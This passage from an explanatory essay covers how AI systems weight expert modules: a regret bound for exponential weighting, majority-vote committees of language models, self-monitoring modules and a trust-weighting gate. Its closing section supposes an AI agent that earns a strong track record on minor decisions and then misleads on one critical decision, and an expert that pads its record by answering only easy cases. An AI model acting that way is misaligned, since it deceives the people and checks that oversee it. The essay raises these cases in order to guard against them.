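The split into planning and habit was less robust. In a version of the two-step task, the control network looked like a planner and the default network like a habit learner, but only with carefully chosen settings. With most other settings, the networks showed mixed patterns, and either could look more like a planner. An engineer who penalizes complexity should therefore expect a simple module and a flexible one, but these won't necessarily match the habit and planning systems that psychologists describe.

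In this method, the control network always makes the final choice, however accurate either network has been, so the method does not arbitrate by reliability. It makes behaviour simpler but doesn't save computation, because both networks run on every step. It also reproduces a drawback of habits. The longer the agent had been rewarded for pressing a lever, the more slowly it stopped when pressing no longer made a difference.

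### A guarantee for weighting by track record

Engineers have a reason to weight experts by their record that does not depend on how the brain works. Suppose a system uses N experts for T rounds, and each expert has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. The system gives each expert a weight proportional to exp(−η × its total past loss), where η sets how quickly the weights respond. A standard mathematical result then limits how much worse the system can do than the best single expert:

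extra loss ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

To see why, add up the experts' weights before rescaling them. The total starts at N. Each round multiplies it by at most exp(−η × the system's loss + η²/8), so a system with large losses shrinks the total quickly. But the total can never be smaller than the best expert's own weight, so the system's loss cannot exceed the best expert's by much. The limit is lowest when η = √(8 ln N / T):

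extra loss ≤ √((T ln N)/2)

With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the extra loss is at most about 34, or 0.034 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, with η reset for the longer period, the limit falls to about 0.0034 per round. Adding experts raises the limit only slightly. If each of the ten experts has an exact copy, the limit for 1,000 rounds rises from about 34 to 39.

The result holds for any sequence of losses, even one that an opponent has designed, but it has other conditions:

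- The system must find out every expert's loss in every round, including those of experts it hardly used. If it learns only the loss of the expert it followed, the guarantee is much weaker.
- The system must draw one expert at random according to the weights, or blend their predictions under a loss for which a blend is never worse than the average expert. Squared error qualifies. If the system draws at random, the limit applies to its expected loss, and an opponent must not know the draw in advance.
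- The designer must know T in advance to choose the best η, although methods that adjust η over time achieve a similar limit.

The guarantee is relative to the best single expert over the whole period, so the system can be poor if all the experts are. If one expert is best in the first half and another in the second, the guarantee does not ensure that the system will follow the change. Wong's gate helped most in this situation.

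A group of experts can also do better than its best member. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) therefore aimed to find the best committee instead of the best single expert. One of their methods starts with all the models and removes those that do not improve the majority vote. The other keeps all the models but gives the more accurate ones more votes.

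When a question has two possible answers and the models' errors are independent, the best weight for a model's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five of the second. The formula does not work for questions with more than two answers, so Liu and Etesami search for the best weights with an optimisation program, which becomes slow with many models.

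The experiments tested methods for learning committees of language models, using feedback after every answer. With nine models answering school mathematics problems, weighted voting reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for a general-purpose learning method. With five models answering yes-or-no questions about a text, the figures were 73.5% and 69.4%. On questions about everyday knowledge, a committee of three models reached 81.0%, compared with 66.4% for another method. These comparisons show that the methods learn good committees efficiently, but they don't measure how much the committees improve on the best single model.

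The need for feedback limits where such systems can work. A benchmark has an answer key, and a program can often check code. But a system that gives medical or business advice may not get feedback on an answer for months, and may never get any on the advice it rejected. The methods also use one overall accuracy for each model, so they cannot account for one model being better at physics and another at law.

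### Systems that monitor their own modules

Some designs are meant to evaluate a module before the outcome is known. In *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, Kawato and Cortese (2021) propose one based on their theory of the brain. Each module contains two models that work in opposite directions. In vision, one infers from an image what objects are present, and the other predicts the image those objects would produce. A large mismatch between the two suggests that the module's interpretation of the scene is poor.

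A monitoring network combines this mismatch with reward prediction errors to compute a responsibility signal for each module, extending the signal that Doya and colleagues used to divide control and learning among modules. Current AI systems often need far more examples than people do. Kawato and Cortese hope that this design will let them learn from fewer, because each module handles a smaller problem and the monitor selects the relevant module.

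The main evidence comes from an experiment in which the correct choice on each trial depended on a pattern of activity in the participant's own brain. Participants did not know about the pattern, but they still learned to choose well within several hundred trials. Those who were better at judging whether their own perceptions were correct earned more. This suggests that self-monitoring and learning are linked, but not that monitoring speeds up learning or that it would do so in a machine.

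Kawato and Cortese also argue that consciousness depends on the *entropy* of the responsibility signals, a measure of how evenly they are spread. An engineer can use this measure without accepting that claim. Four modules with equal signals have an entropy of 2 bits, while signals of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.24 bits. High entropy means that no module clearly fits the situation, so a system could ask for help when the entropy is high.

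Low entropy is less reassuring, because the signals only compare the modules with each other. With Doya's formula and σ² at 0.1, two modules with summed squared errors of 10 and 11 get weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so entropy is low even though both are doing badly. Collins and Koechlin's PROBE model avoids this problem by including the possibility that no known strategy fits. A similar "none of these" option would be useful in an AI system, and it is one of the more specific suggestions engineers can take from the experiments on people.

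Researchers have proposed similar self-monitoring for language models. *Predictive metacognition* describes a model with two parallel streams, one that writes an answer and one that estimates how good and how certain the answer is. Training reduces the difference between predicted confidence and whether the answer was right. If it minimises the squared difference, the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. This approach requires correct answers during training rather than during use, but the confidence estimates may be wrong for questions unlike those in the training data.

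### When ordinary training does as well

Engineers should check whether simple learned weights are enough before adding a special arbitration mechanism. *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that estimates how far to trust each expert on each question. The three experts were the same language model, instructed to answer as a specialist in medicine, physics or computer science. The questions came from ten subjects in a standard multiple-choice test.

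| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Medical specialist alone | 55.4% |
| Physics specialist alone | 60.3% |
| Computer science specialist alone | 62.1% |
| Fixed weights learned from data | 66.5% |
| Weights that depend on the question | 66.5% |
| Always using the matching specialist | 67.2% |

Combining the experts helped, but changing their weights from question to question did not improve accuracy. There was little room for improvement, since even perfectly matching questions to specialists added only 0.7 percentage points. Another version of the question-dependent gate gave the most realistic confidence estimates of any combining method, but was less accurate, at 64.8%. It may still be the better choice when a person has to decide whether to check an answer.

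The gate's measure of trust also has a flaw. It gives an expert more weight if removing that expert's answer would change the gate's prediction more, which measures how informative the answer is rather than whether it is right. If the physics specialist reliably got some kind of question wrong, the gate could learn to rule out the specialist's answer. That answer would then receive a large weight because it is informative, and the final weighted average would move towards the wrong answer.

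Wong's result for equally reliable experts and Tenali's for fixed weights both suggest that a changing reliability record helps when the experts' relative accuracy changes after training, or faster than ordinary training can follow. If each expert's strengths are stable and the training data cover them, the router can learn them in advance. A router can also learn from a reliability record without a formula from psychology if engineers supply each expert's recent errors as extra inputs.

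A fair test of the human-inspired gate would therefore compare it with a fixed blend and with a trained router that receives the same record of errors. All three should have the same experts and the same amount of computation, and the test should include both stable and changing conditions. None of the studies here makes this full comparison, so the success of a brain-inspired system is weak evidence that its resemblance to the brain helped. People may arbitrate partly to save mental effort, a reason that doesn't apply to a machine with enough spare computing power to run every expert.

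### Shared errors and gamed records

A group of accurate experts is less useful if they make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when they always fail together. The vote can even be less accurate than a single model. If exactly two of the three models fail on 45% of questions, with each pair failing equally often, and none fails on the rest, each model is still right 70% of the time but the majority is right only 55% of the time.

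The models' individual records are identical in all three cases, so a gate that uses only those records cannot identify the best committee. Liu and Etesami argue that their guarantees hold even when errors are correlated, because their methods select models by individual accuracy. But their formula for committee accuracy assumes independence, so it would give 78% in every case. A safer method would also record the committee's own performance and how often each pair of models fails together.

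Shared errors are likely in practice. Tenali's specialists are the same model with different instructions, so all three probably lack any fact missing from its training. Even different models may have learned from much the same text. Kawato and Cortese's modules have a similar problem, because the two models in a module can agree and both be wrong.

A track record can also mislead if an expert gains something from having more control. Suppose an AI agent gives good advice on 999 minor decisions and then bad advice on one decision that matters 100 times as much. Its record is excellent when the system should ignore it. The mathematical guarantee doesn't help, because including the important decision means losses must range from 0 to 100, which raises the limit on extra loss from 34 to about 3,400. That is more than 1,099, the largest possible loss over all 1,000 decisions.

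An expert could also improve its record by influencing which cases count, such as by answering only easy questions. Engineers can make this harder by scoring every expert on the same cases, including some that the experts cannot recognise as tests, and by limiting any one expert's control over important decisions. Human experiments offer limited guidance here. Habit and planning belong to the same person, so there is no incentive for either to mislead the arbitrator. The adviser in the study by Diaconescu and colleagues had a motive to mislead, and people relied on the advice less when its accuracy was changing. But people can respond this way only if the adviser's accuracy changes visibly, and the accuracy of an expert that waits for one important decision to mislead would not visibly change beforehand.
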